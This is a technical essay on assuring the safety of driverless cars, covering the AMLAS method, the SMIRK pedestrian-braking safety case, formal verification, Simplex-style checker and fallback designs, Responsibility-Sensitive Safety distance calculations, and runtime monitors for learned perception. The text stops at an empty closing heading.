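AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a learned component. Paterson and colleagues describe six stages, which developers carry out alongside ordinary development and repeat when a later stage exposes a problem.

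| Stage | Work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Assign vehicle safety requirements to the component, for a stated environment | Component requirements and an argument for the scope |
| Requirements | Translate them into performance and robustness figures for the network | Expert reviews or simulations that support the translation |
| Data | Define and collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | Justification of the data requirements, collection log, data checks |
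| Learning | Train candidate networks and select one | Log of design decisions, internal test results |
| Verification | Test independently on unseen data, with formal proof where possible | Verification results and a justification of the data used |
| Deployment | Install the network on the car's hardware and test it there | Log of assumptions, hardware validation, integration tests |

The stop-sign example shows the kinds of problems the stages can uncover. The developers' images come from Germany, so they must remove signs that British roads do not have. Heavy rain is underrepresented, so they add synthetic images. The car's computer needs a compressed version of the network, which may perform worse than the one they tested, so they repeat the verification on the car's hardware. The verification data should also be deliberately difficult, and the people who collect it must be independent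 of those who train the network.

The weakest step is in the requirements stage, where the example replaces three requirements with a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The original requirements are that the component find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a false one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Mean average precision combines missed, false and badly placed signs, so the developers have to show separately that 0.90 is high enough to guarantee each requirement. Whether the original figures are adequate also depends on the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a 1% false-alarm rate would allow a false stop sign about every three seconds, which is tolerable only if a later component requires the sign to appear in several frames.

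AMLAS therefore organises the evidence but does not determine how much is enough. The open questions that Paterson and colleagues list include how to define precise safety metrics for learned components and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds. The method also concentrates on supervised learning, so it fits perception components better than planners trained by reinforcement learning.

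### A published safety case for a pedestrian detector

Developers rarely publish complete safety cases, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system. The Swedish research project behind it applied AMLAS and released the code and data. SMIRK runs only in a simulator. Its domain is a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. It is a Level 1 system, so a human driver remains responsible for the rest of the driving.

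When the simulated radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a network with about 7.5 million parameters checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network compresses and reconstructs that part of the image. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike the training data, so SMIRK rejects the detection. Simple rules also screen out impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

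The project team added this filter to prevent "ghost braking", where the car brakes hard for something that isn't a pedestrian. They judged that a driver could do little about a sudden false stop but could easily brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK missed. That reasoning doesn't hold for a driverless car, because there is no driver to brake.

The team generated 4,928 pedestrian scenarios with eight simulated people. Three of the eight appeared in the development data and two in internal tests. The other three, a businesswoman, a child and a road worker, appeared only in the final verification set of 208,884 images. Engineers who had taken no part in training ran the final tests.

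| Measure on the verification images | Limit | Detector alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. The filter corrected that but raised the share of missed pedestrians nearly eighteenfold. About 92% of the additional misses were of the road worker, although all three verification figures were new to the system. The filter was meant to reject traffic cones and boxes, but it had also learned to reject a person in unfamiliar clothes, and cars need to recognise road workers.

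The written requirement allows two or more missed frames in up to 1% of five-frame sequences, but the results apply a limit of 3%. With the filter on, SMIRK meets only the 3% limit, yet the safety case concludes that the system meets every requirement. Readers can catch this inconsistency because the team published both numbers, which is a good reason to publish safety cases.

The same results show that errors cluster. Within 80 metres, the detector alone missed the pedestrian in 0.14% of the images that contained one. If misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more misses. The actual figure is about 70 times higher. A person who is hard to detect in one frame is usually hard to detect in the next, so a developer cannot multiply single-frame miss rates to estimate the chance of missing someone for a whole second.

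The team also ran the complete system through 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations of distance, speed, direction and appearance so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead, and the car could not stop in time. Detection was perfect in both, so a detector can meet its requirements even when the vehicle hits a pedestrian.

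Testing pairs of conditions saves much work, but it can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine, such as a dark coat, rain and darkness. The number of images is also misleading, because the verification set's more than 200,000 pictures of pedestrians show only three different people, all computer-generated. The set provides good evidence about distances and walking directions but very weak evidence about the range of people a car will meet.

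### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove a statement about every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tested. For neural networks, the most useful results so far concern local robustness. Take an image x that the network f classifies correctly, and choose a small limit ε on how much the image may change. A proof of local robustness establishes that

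f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ‖x′ − x‖ measures the size of the change. If x shows a pedestrian and ε allows each pixel to become slightly brighter or darker, no such change can make the network lose the pedestrian. No amount of testing could establish this, because even a small ε allows an enormous number of altered images.

The proof covers only images within ε of the ones the developer starts from. An image of a different person, or of the same person in a different pose, differs by far more than that. A developer also cannot prove that the network detects every pedestrian, because a proof needs a formal statement of the property, and that would require the missing definition of a pedestrian.

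Small pixel changes may also have little to do with real driving, so some researchers verify changes that have a physical meaning. Paterson and colleagues describe DeepCert, a tool that models fog of increasing density and can prove that no fog below a certain level changes the network's answer on any image in the verification set. Their illustrative stop-sign detector meets its requirement up to a fog level of 0.5 on the model's scale. This supports the robustness claim if the domain never includes thicker fog and the modelled fog resembles real fog. Other methods can check whether small changes make a detector stop detecting an object altogether.

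Network size is the main obstacle to formal verification. Many networks are built from units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Each unit therefore has two possible states, and a verifier that checked every combination for 300 units would face up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Practical tools rule out many cases together by calculating bounds on each unit's output, but the computation can still grow very quickly with network size. Paterson and colleagues conclude that current techniques do not scale to the networks used in many industrial applications. Formal proof can therefore strengthen the safety case for a small network or a narrow property, but it cannot yet serve as the main evidence for a robotaxi's whole perception system.

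### What testing leaves to the monitor

A developer can split the target between a detector and its monitor, as with a planner. If the target is one fatal error per 100 million miles, a robotaxi passes one occupied crossing per mile, and the monitor and fallback handle 99.9% of potentially fatal misses, the detector needs about 300,000 crossings without such a miss to support its share. Simulation can supply that many crossings, but they would have to represent the people, weather and combinations of conditions that the car will meet, and no developer can show that it has listed them all.

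At release, developers therefore have not proved that the detector will recognise kinds of people missing from its data, cope with untested combinations of conditions, or avoid long runs of missed frames. What the detector encounters can also change after release, for example when a city gives its road workers new uniforms. AMLAS requires developers to record their assumptions about the inputs the network will receive and to check during operation whether those assumptions still hold.

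A monitor for a driverless car has to handle these cases as they happen, and the way the car responds to a rejection can undo the monitor's benefit. In SMIRK, for example, the system does not brake when its filter rejects an unfamiliar object. A car without a driver would need to treat that object as a possible person and slow down, even though this would cause some unnecessary braking for cones and boxes.

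## Choosing the trajectory checker and the fallback

The developer hopes to base the safety argument on the trajectory checker and the fallback, which engineers can keep fairly simple, so that the planner can be as complex as good driving requires. This works only if the checker has an accurate picture of the road and the fallback can always get the car to safety. Both conditions are harder to meet when nobody is in the driver's seat.

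### Simplex

The design predates robotaxis. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", and engineers now call it the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

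Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of sorting a list. An engineer has a slow sorting program that she has proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. The fast program runs first, behind an interface that lets it reorder the items but not add, delete or change any. A short routine then reads through the result once to check that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses a deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final output is correct whatever the fast program does.

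Steering a vehicle is different because there is often no way to tell whether a command is right. Sha's solution is to accept a command only if it would leave the vehicle in a state that the simple controller could handle. The Boeing 777 uses this principle. Its main flight-control software is new and complex, and its backup uses control laws that had been in service for more than 25 years on the older 747. The main software should keep the aircraft within the limits where the backup can fly it.

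In Sha's account, the guarantee holds only if faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple component or the software that switches between them. The simple component must also run on time and still work under every fault the designers have assumed.

### Doer, checker and fallback

Car engineers usually split the design into a doer, a checker and a fallback. The doer is the main driving software. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a checking side that can approve the doer's output, reject it, or switch to a separate channel that brings the car to a minimal risk condition. The separate channel matters in a driverless car because a checker alone can reject a trajectory but cannot supply another one for the car to follow.

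An industry working group reviewed the published architectures for highly automated driving and found that the most suitable ones shared this pattern. Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024), which previews the group's results, adds that the subsystems are hard to make independent enough once engineers turn the diagram into hardware and software.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a production example, BMW's Level 3 system. In the paper's simplified version, a "comfort channel" does the ordinary driving but is not relied on for safety. Three other channels, based on radar, camera and lidar, each track objects and check that the car keeps a safe distance. If two of the three request emergency braking, the car brakes. Requiring two requests protects against one sensor missing an obstacle or reporting one that isn't there.

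Voting works for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to brake, but there may be no majority when three systems each draw the lane in a different place. Mobileye addresses this problem with Primary-Guardian-Fallback, which Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz explain using this lane example in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. The Primary predicts where the lane is, and the Guardian checks whether that prediction is valid. If it is, the car uses it. If not, the car uses the Fallback's own prediction.

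The combined output is wrong only if at least two of the three systems fail. Either the Guardian accepts a bad prediction from the Primary, or the car switches to the Fallback and the Fallback is wrong too. If each system fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the chance of a wrong output is on the order of ε². Real failures may well not be independent, which could change this estimate a great deal.

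Primary-Guardian-Fallback resembles Simplex, but its safety argument is different. In Simplex, engineers trust the fallback because it is simple and verified. Mobileye describes its Fallback as a second complete self-driving system that can produce its own trajectory. This lets the car keep driving after a rejection, which is an advantage in traffic, but the second system is nearly as hard to verify as the first. The safety argument therefore depends on the systems failing at different times.

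### What a guarantee requires

When Simplex is applied to a car, a situation includes the car's speed and position and everything around it. A situation is recoverable if the fallback can bring the car to a safe stop from there without a crash. The checker accepts a path only if every situation the path could lead to before the next check is recoverable.

If the car starts in R, it stays there, because each accepted path keeps it in R and, after a rejection, the fallback starts from a situation it can handle. This holds whatever paths the planner proposes.

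Computing all of R is usually too hard. The 2026 review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* describes a more practical method, in which the software verifies at each step that at least one drivable path leads to a safe state within a limited time. The car keeps that path in reserve until it accepts a new one.

A guarantee of this kind needs three things:

- **A sound check.** The checker never accepts a path that leaves R.
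- **A safe action that is always available.** The fallback can act in time from anywhere in R, even after the fault that caused the rejection.
- **Correct inputs.** The checker and the fallback both have an accurate description of x.

In the sorting example, all three are easy. The check is complete, the slow program can start at any time because an unsorted list does no harm in the meantime, and the list itself is the input. A moving car has none of these advantages. Mathematical work on trajectory checkers has made the most progress on the soundness of the check.

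### A worked check for following distance

The best-known set of rules for a checker is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye. Their 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

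For the car in front, the rule asks how large the gap must be if the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. It assumes that the following car reacts late, and is even speeding up until it reacts. The minimum gap is

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v is the following car's speed, u the lead car's speed, ρ the response time, a the most the following car may accelerate during that time, b the least it will then brake, and B the most the lead car will brake.

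Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h. The response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s².

1. While it responds, the following car covers 15 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 7.75 metres and speeds up to 16 m/s.
2. Braking from 16 m/s at 4 m/s² takes another 16² / 8 = 32 metres.
3. The lead car stops within 15² / 16 = 14.06 metres.
4. The gap must be at least 7.75 + 32 − 14.06 = 25.7 metres.

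If the gap is smaller than this, the situation is "dangerous" and the following car must respond properly. It may accelerate by no more than a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front. The gap would have to become too small before any crash, and responding from that moment leaves enough room to avoid one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for motion along the lane with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. Its method also extends the proof from the mathematical model to the code compiled from that model.

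The proof depends on the chosen numbers. If the lead car can brake at 10 m/s², the required gap grows to 28.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the following car cannot know the lead car's true limit, and that assuming unlimited braking is the same as treating every car ahead as stationary, which here would require a gap of almost 40 metres. Other drivers would keep moving into that gap, and the robotaxi would have to drop back each time. They therefore want regulators to set reasonable values, which makes the size of the remaining risk partly a policy decision.

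The value for the car's own braking matters just as much, because it is an assumption about how hard the fallback can brake. If a slippery road allows only 3 m/s² instead of 4, the car needs a gap of 36.4 metres. A checker that still uses 25.7 metres will accept gaps too short for the car to avoid a collision by braking.

The rules guarantee that the car will not cause a crash, but not that it will never be in one. A car boxed in on a freeway cannot avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it. Crashes would disappear only if everyone followed the rules, which *The Safety Shell* (2023) considers unlikely as long as people share the road with automated cars.

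### How a perception error gets past the check

Suppose the lead car is 22 metres ahead and the perception system reports 27. The checker compares 27 with the required 25.7 and accepts the path. If the lead car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the robotaxi responds as the rule assumes, the robotaxi has 3.7 metres too little room to stop and hits the stopped car at about 20 km/h. This can happen even with a correct formula and bug-free checker code.

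An error in speed has the same effect. If the lead car is travelling at 10 m/s and perception reports 15, the safe gap is 33.5 metres, but the checker requires only 25.7. If perception misses the car altogether, the checker does not calculate a gap for it.

Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, said in Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018) that the guarantee that the car will not cause an accident applies only if there was no sensing mistake. This is a demanding condition for a system with learned perception. The formal rules remove one source of error, bad decisions made on good information, but perception must be assured in some other way.

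A checker is weakest when it relies on the same perception output as the planner. *The Safety Shell* calls this the most limited form of the design, and places both Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and Nvidia's similar Safety Force Field in it. In the night-time crossing scene, if perception misses the pedestrian, the planner proposes to drive on and the checker finds the path clear. The checker is still useful because it would catch a planner that ignored a detected pedestrian. Other designs give the checker a second perception channel or compare two descriptions of the scene, and Perception Simplex applies Sha's idea to obstacle detection.

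### What developers have disclosed

The companies describe quite different checkers. Waymo has an onboard validation layer that it calls independent. This separate, AI-based system checks every trajectory the main software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo says the layer's techniques include reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it is very different from a short verified program.

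The layer's independence depends on where its information comes from. In its earlier account of the same architecture, Waymo explains that one learned component, the World Decoder, both generates the car's trajectories and produces signals for validating them. If the layer relied on those signals alone, an error in the shared network could produce both a bad trajectory and signals that make it look safe. An assessor would need to know how much other information the layer uses, which neither account shows.

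Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, builds fixed rules into how its software chooses a path. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, calls these rules invariants and gives stopping at red lights as an example. Beyond these rules, the system learns from expert drivers. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains that the software proposes many possible behaviours, ranks them, follows the best one, and repeats this many times a second. The ranking is mainly learned. The invariants matter most in rare situations, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down an interstate, where there may be no good human examples to learn from.

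This arrangement avoids a handover when the planner's top-ranked path breaks a rule, because the software takes another path. But a rule depends on how the system represents the things it refers to. Bagnell notes that "don't depart the roadway" means nothing unless the system has an internal notion of the roadway, and if that notion is wrong, the truck can obey the rule and still leave the road.

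Mobileye combines its formal driving rules with redundant perception and Primary-Guardian-Fallback. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also use an end-to-end network that outputs control commands, but only as one redundant component, and they do not require it to run for a long time between failures.

Wayve, a London company that licenses driving software to carmakers, goes furthest in the other direction. According to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), its end-to-end system produces a safety map of the surrounding traffic and identifies safe paths for the car. The judgement about safety is therefore learned too. Nissan plans to use the system in a people-mover by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief calls the system the most advanced but says it is hard to see how it makes decisions.

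According to Axios, Tesla also uses an end-to-end system, with cameras as its only onboard sensors. Such a system may still have a checker after the network. Urmson expects that any system sold as end-to-end will in practice have extra code on its output, for instance to make the car stop fully at stop signs. But a checker in Tesla's cars would also have to rely on cameras, so glare or darkness could affect both the network and the checker.

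### Whether the checker should contain learned parts

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) advise against using machine learning in the monitor in their safety-argument templates for autonomous systems. They argue that the monitor needs more assurance than the component it checks. Machine learning could make the monitor's behaviour impossible to verify, and would rule out some conventional techniques for building confidence in it. They write the recovery actions in conventional software for the same reason. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) similarly recommends that a supervisor be deterministic and transparent.

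The argument for learning is that fixed rules cover only the situations someone anticipated. Wayve's vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic becomes brittle in situations that are hard to predict, whereas human drivers stay safe by becoming cautious when they don't know what comes next. Wayve sells the learned alternative, but a closed construction zone illustrates his point. The lane may be physically empty, with only cones and a sign to show that it is shut, so a checker that looks only for collisions will accept a path through it.

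Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, measured this gap in a highway simulator. They fed a car faulty high-level commands, some of which sent it into restricted areas, and ran each safety method 108 times. Three methods that checked only for immediate or predicted driving risk detected none of the faults that made the trip impossible to complete properly. A monitor that also checked the route and restricted areas raised the share of successful trips from 0.44 to 0.73. However, the monitor was given the restricted areas as an input, while a real car has to recognise them from cones and signs using learned perception. Learning doesn't guarantee success either, as Waymo's cars had a validation layer and still drove repeatedly into freeway construction zones.

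The two positions differ less than they seem to. BMW's safety check is a simple distance rule with a simple vote, as the cautious advice recommends, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses neural networks for the radar, camera and lidar tracking that supplies the check's inputs. The engineers train these networks on separate data sets to make simultaneous failures less likely. In a car that has to recognise people and vehicles, "no learning in the checker" usually means only that the final rule is not learned.

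To prevent collisions, the better choice is a fixed rule that the planner cannot override, using perception that is as separate from the planner's as the developer can make it. Learned checks can then reject additional paths. If a path must pass both, an error in the learned check cannot admit a path that the fixed rule forbids, so engineers can still rely on whatever they have proved about the rule. However, requiring both causes more false interventions.

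### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines learned and conventional parts in another way. Several learned perception models run in parallel on different sensors. A function monitor compares the objects they report inside a zone around the car and excludes any model that disagrees too much with the others. The zone's size depends on speed, steering and braking distance. A learned anomaly monitor looks for scenes unlike the training data. When it finds one, the car is supposed to switch to a fallback perception system that uses no learning. The fallback groups lidar points into clusters and compares their shapes with fixed sizes, treating rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians.

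The team tried both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they stuck a poster of a car on a box. The camera model classified it as a truck and the lidar model detected no vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. In the other test, a person lay on the ground in the car's path. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car stopped. After the team retrained the perception model on the recording, the model recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised a flag.

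The team tested two staged scenes and reported no error rates. They also did not test the switch to the fallback perception, so the car's only response was to stop. That switch should be tested on hard cases, because a rule written for people standing up may not recognize a person lying on the road as a cylinder. The car could then abandon its learned perception in a scene that the simpler system handles badly.

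### Where the car goes after a rejection

With no person to take over, a driverless car has to choose among manoeuvres that all have drawbacks.

| Fallback | When it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep following the last accepted path | The planner fails briefly | The path is soon out of date |
| Switch to a second driving system | The main planner is faulty | Both systems may share the fault |
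| Continue slowly with limited functions | Sensing is degraded | Faster traffic comes up behind |
| Pull over | Steering and perception still work | There may be no space to reach |
| Stop in the lane | Nothing else is possible | Others may hit the car, or it may block them |

A minimal risk manoeuvre brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, often by pulling over or stopping in the lane. Stopping in the lane is usually acceptable on a city street at 30 km/h, but on a freeway it can be the most dangerous option. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 158 metres to stop. If the robotaxi has stopped beyond a bend or in fog, that driver may not see it in time.

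Developers therefore arrange fallbacks in layers. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a system that first continues the last planned manoeuvre, then tries a fail-safe path, and finally makes an emergency stop. The system accepts a lane change only if the car could still follow a fail-safe path that avoids everywhere other vehicles might be. The emergency stop is for cases where the assumptions behind that path have failed, and it is not verified. This is reasonable because the car would have no alternative if the stop were rejected, but it means the safety guarantee does not cover the stop.

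The newer *AutoAgent0* (2026) has the same gap. This driving system plans recovery manoeuvres and verifies them before use. If no path passes the check, the car brakes, but this braking does not have the same assurance as a verified path. A safety case has to treat the final fallback as a separate hazard and estimate how often the car will use it and on what kinds of road.

The condition that triggers a fallback can also make it fail. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of a car that detects a steering failure and brakes to a stop. If a slippery road caused the steering problem, it also lengthens the braking distance, and the car may crash before it stops. In extreme weather, the framework's example design relies on driver takeover or a minimal risk manoeuvre, but a car without a driver has only the manoeuvre. Switching between systems also adds faults, and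 *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* notes that research on safety algorithms tends to neglect the handover logic and the ways it can fail.

### The cost of false interventions

A checker that rejects too many trajectories can make the car less safe, for example by making it brake hard for no visible reason and surprise the driver behind. Bloomfield and colleagues list overzealous monitors among the reasons to doubt a safety argument, because the monitors' interventions can cause unsafe behaviour elsewhere in the system.

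Even a very low error rate produces many false interventions. Suppose a checker judges ten paths a second and wrongly rejects one in a million. Each car then has a false intervention about every 28 hours of driving, and a fleet of 1,500 cars driving twelve hours a day has about 650 a day. If each one triggers an emergency stop, the developer has created a new hazard, but passengers may not notice if most only ease off the accelerator for a moment. The developer therefore has to consider the fallback's severity when deciding how strict the checker should be.

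*SafetyNet* (2021) describes a rule-based layer that checks whether each path from a planner trained on human driving is physically drivable, legal and free of likely collisions. If a path fails, the system picks the acceptable alternative closest to it, which is a milder response than an emergency stop. In simulation, the layer cut collisions by 95%. Collision counts don't capture the problems caused by a car that hesitates at every junction, so a developer has to measure those separately.

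False interventions are also hard to count on the road because, as with a test driver's takeover, nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes how to count them in simulation by recording runs without the monitor and replaying them with it switched on. The count is then only as accurate as the simulator's model of how other drivers behave.

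### Remote staff and Level 5

Remote staff can help a driverless car, but they cannot replace the fallback. In the Connected Dependability Cage, a control centre receives camera and lidar data from the fleet. When a car cannot resolve a problem, a human operator receives an alert and takes over control and responsibility for safety. The operator can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send someone to it.

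Remote help is too slow to save the pedestrian in the dark coat. Suppose an operator is watching that car, the video and the command together take 0.2 seconds to travel, and the operator reacts in 1.5 seconds. At 40 km/h the car covers 19 metres before the command arrives and needs another 12 to stop, a total of 31 metres, but the pedestrian is only 30 metres away. In practice the operator would probably be looking at another car, and would need an alert from the same onboard system that missed the pedestrian. Remote help is valuable once the car has stopped or slowed, for example to decide whether it may pass a blocked lane. The safety case should not rely on remote staff to prevent a crash that is a second or two away, and it should show that the car can wait safely if the connection fails.

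At Level 4, a developer can simplify the fallback by limiting where and when the car drives, for example by excluding a tunnel with no room to pull over or recalling the fleet before snow arrives. A Level 5 car has no such limits, so it needs a safe action on every road and in all weather that a human driver could manage, including places where both stopping and continuing are dangerous.

On ice, the robotaxi might be able to brake at only 1 m/s² while the car ahead is on a dry patch. With the other numbers unchanged, the following-distance rule would then require a gap of about 122 metres at 54 km/h, up from 25.7. A Level 5 car could keep that gap everywhere, but it would be useless in ordinary traffic. It could instead slow down and widen the gap only when the road is icy, but it would have to detect the ice before it needed to brake.

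## Monitoring learned perception

If perception misses a pedestrian, a trajectory checker that uses the same perception will accept a path through them. A perception monitor is meant to catch that error, but Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, point out that a car has no ground truth, such as labelled images, to compare the output with while it is driving.

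A miss is also harder to notice than most other errors, because the detector reports nothing where the person is, just as it would for an empty road. If a detector confuses a cyclist with a pedestrian, a monitor can at least examine the reported object. To catch a miss, the monitor needs other evidence, such as image quality, the network's internal activity, earlier frames or a second sensor.

### Threats to perception

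Ferreira and colleagues group the threats by what is unusual about the input, because this affects how a monitor can detect the problem and what the car can do about it.

| Threat | Road example | Difficulty for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Error on a familiar input | The detector misses an ordinary pedestrian in daylight | Nothing about the image is unusual |
| New kind of object | A dog crosses, and the network has no category for dogs | No label is right, so trying again cannot help |
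| Changed conditions | Fog, darkness or a faulty camera degrades the image | The detector may cope with mild cases and fail in severe ones |
| Familiar object that looks different | A truck lies overturned in the lane | The image is clean, so removing noise does not help |
| Deliberate attack | Someone paints lines on the road that the network takes for a lane | The attack may fool the monitor too |

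Errors on familiar inputs are easy to neglect. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote their survey, the best object detector on one standard benchmark had a mean average precision of about 63% on test images from the same source as its training images.

They also warn that a backup sensor does not solve the problem of the overturned truck, which is true if the car has to recognise it as a truck. But to avoid hitting it, the car only needs to know that something large and solid is in the lane, and lidar can detect that whichever way up the truck is.

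### How monitors look for errors

Some monitors estimate how uncertain the network is. The network's own scores look like probabilities because a final step called softmax scales them to add up to one, but a wrong output can still score highly. Measuring how much several outputs for the same image vary gives a better estimate. An ensemble gets these outputs from several separately trained networks, while Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times, with different units switched off at random in each run.

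Suppose two networks each give a 50% probability that a shape is a pedestrian. They agree that the image is ambiguous. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but at least one of them is badly wrong. Mutual information separates the two cases:

I = H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here pᵢ is the probability from network i, p̄ is the average probability, and H measures uncertainty in bits. I is 0 in the first case and about 0.71 in the second. An older survey, *Run-time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021), describes simulator tests in which mutual information showed promise as a warning of an approaching crash. It also reports that ensembles have repeatedly performed well.

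However, networks trained on the same data can all miss the same person, in which case their outputs agree despite the error. Repeated runs also take time. If one run takes 40 milliseconds, ten in succession take 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 4.4 metres.

Out-of-distribution detection instead measures how far an input lies from the training data. One method is the reconstruction test that SMIRK's filter used. Another takes the list of numbers z that a layer inside the detector produces for an image. From the training images of each class, engineers calculate the average μ and the covariance Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then

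D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

A difference counts for more if the training images rarely varied in that way. The monitor rejects the input if D² is above a threshold for every class.

Activation monitors record which units in a layer switch on for the training images. If a stored pattern is 10110 and a new image produces 10011, the two differ in two places. A monitor can raise an alarm when even the closest stored pattern differs from the new one in too many places. The method needs little memory, but Ferreira and colleagues found no accepted rule for choosing which layer to monitor, and results vary from one dataset to another.

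Consistency monitors check the detector's outputs for contradictions. A pedestrian should not disappear and reappear from frame to frame, so a track that suddenly ends may indicate a miss. With two cameras, the monitor can also check whether an object detected in one view appears where it should in the other. Checking consistency over time cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the detector has missed from the start, because there is no earlier track to compare against.

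Comparing different kinds of sensor can fill that gap, as in the Connected Dependability Cage. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar monitor that compares the camera's object list with the lidar's. The sensors run at different rates, so the monitor must allow for movement between measurements. The team tested it only with a model car in a laboratory and did not measure error rates. If both sensors miss a pedestrian, their lists still agree, so the monitor reports no error.

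The remaining approach is to train a second network to predict when the first will fail. Vardal and colleagues did this for a speed-sign classifier that was 98% accurate on clean images. They added five levels of haze and five of blur to 4,110 images, which gave 25 sets and 102,750 images. They sorted the sets into three categories by the classifier's accuracy on each. At 70% or above, the car could drive normally. Between 40% and 70%, it would have to limit its speed, and below 40% it would have to stop driving itself. The second network learned to assign images to these categories with 92% accuracy.

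That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a monitor that always answered "normal" would have been right for 15 of the 25 sets, or 60% of the time. The labels also describe whole sets, and a set counts as normal even if the classifier misreads almost three in ten of its signs. Such a monitor can detect that conditions have become too poor for the classifier, but not that the classifier has misread a particular sign.

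### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing out-of-distribution monitors on the object detector's actual errors, rather than on how well they separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, as is often done. An object detector may correctly recognise a bus painted in colours absent from its training data, and rejecting that output only reduces the car's ability to drive. It may also miss an ordinary pedestrian in ordinary light, and a monitor that checks for unfamiliar images will accept that output.

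Even that is not enough for a safety case, because most perception errors do no harm. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore score what happens after each output. Let S be a score for the safety of what follows and M a score for the car's progress. Averaged over the test inputs, the three measures are:

- **Safety gain:** S with the monitor minus S without it.
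- **Residual hazard:** S with perfect perception minus S with the monitor.
- **Availability cost:** M without the monitor minus M with it.

Suppose a detector makes 50 errors in 1,000 images, and each error counts as one unit of hazard. A monitor rejects 30 of the wrong outputs and 95 correct ones. Per image, its safety gain is 0.03, its residual hazard is 0.02 and its availability cost is 0.095. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard without a monitor, here 0.05. The monitor therefore removes 0.03/0.05, or 60%, of the hazard. If S counts crashes, this share is the monitor's coverage.

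Safety gain can also be negative. In a test of emergency drone landings, Guerin and colleagues found that the monitor sometimes rejected the only safe landing site. A false intervention can similarly make a car stop somewhere dangerous.

### What the benchmarks show

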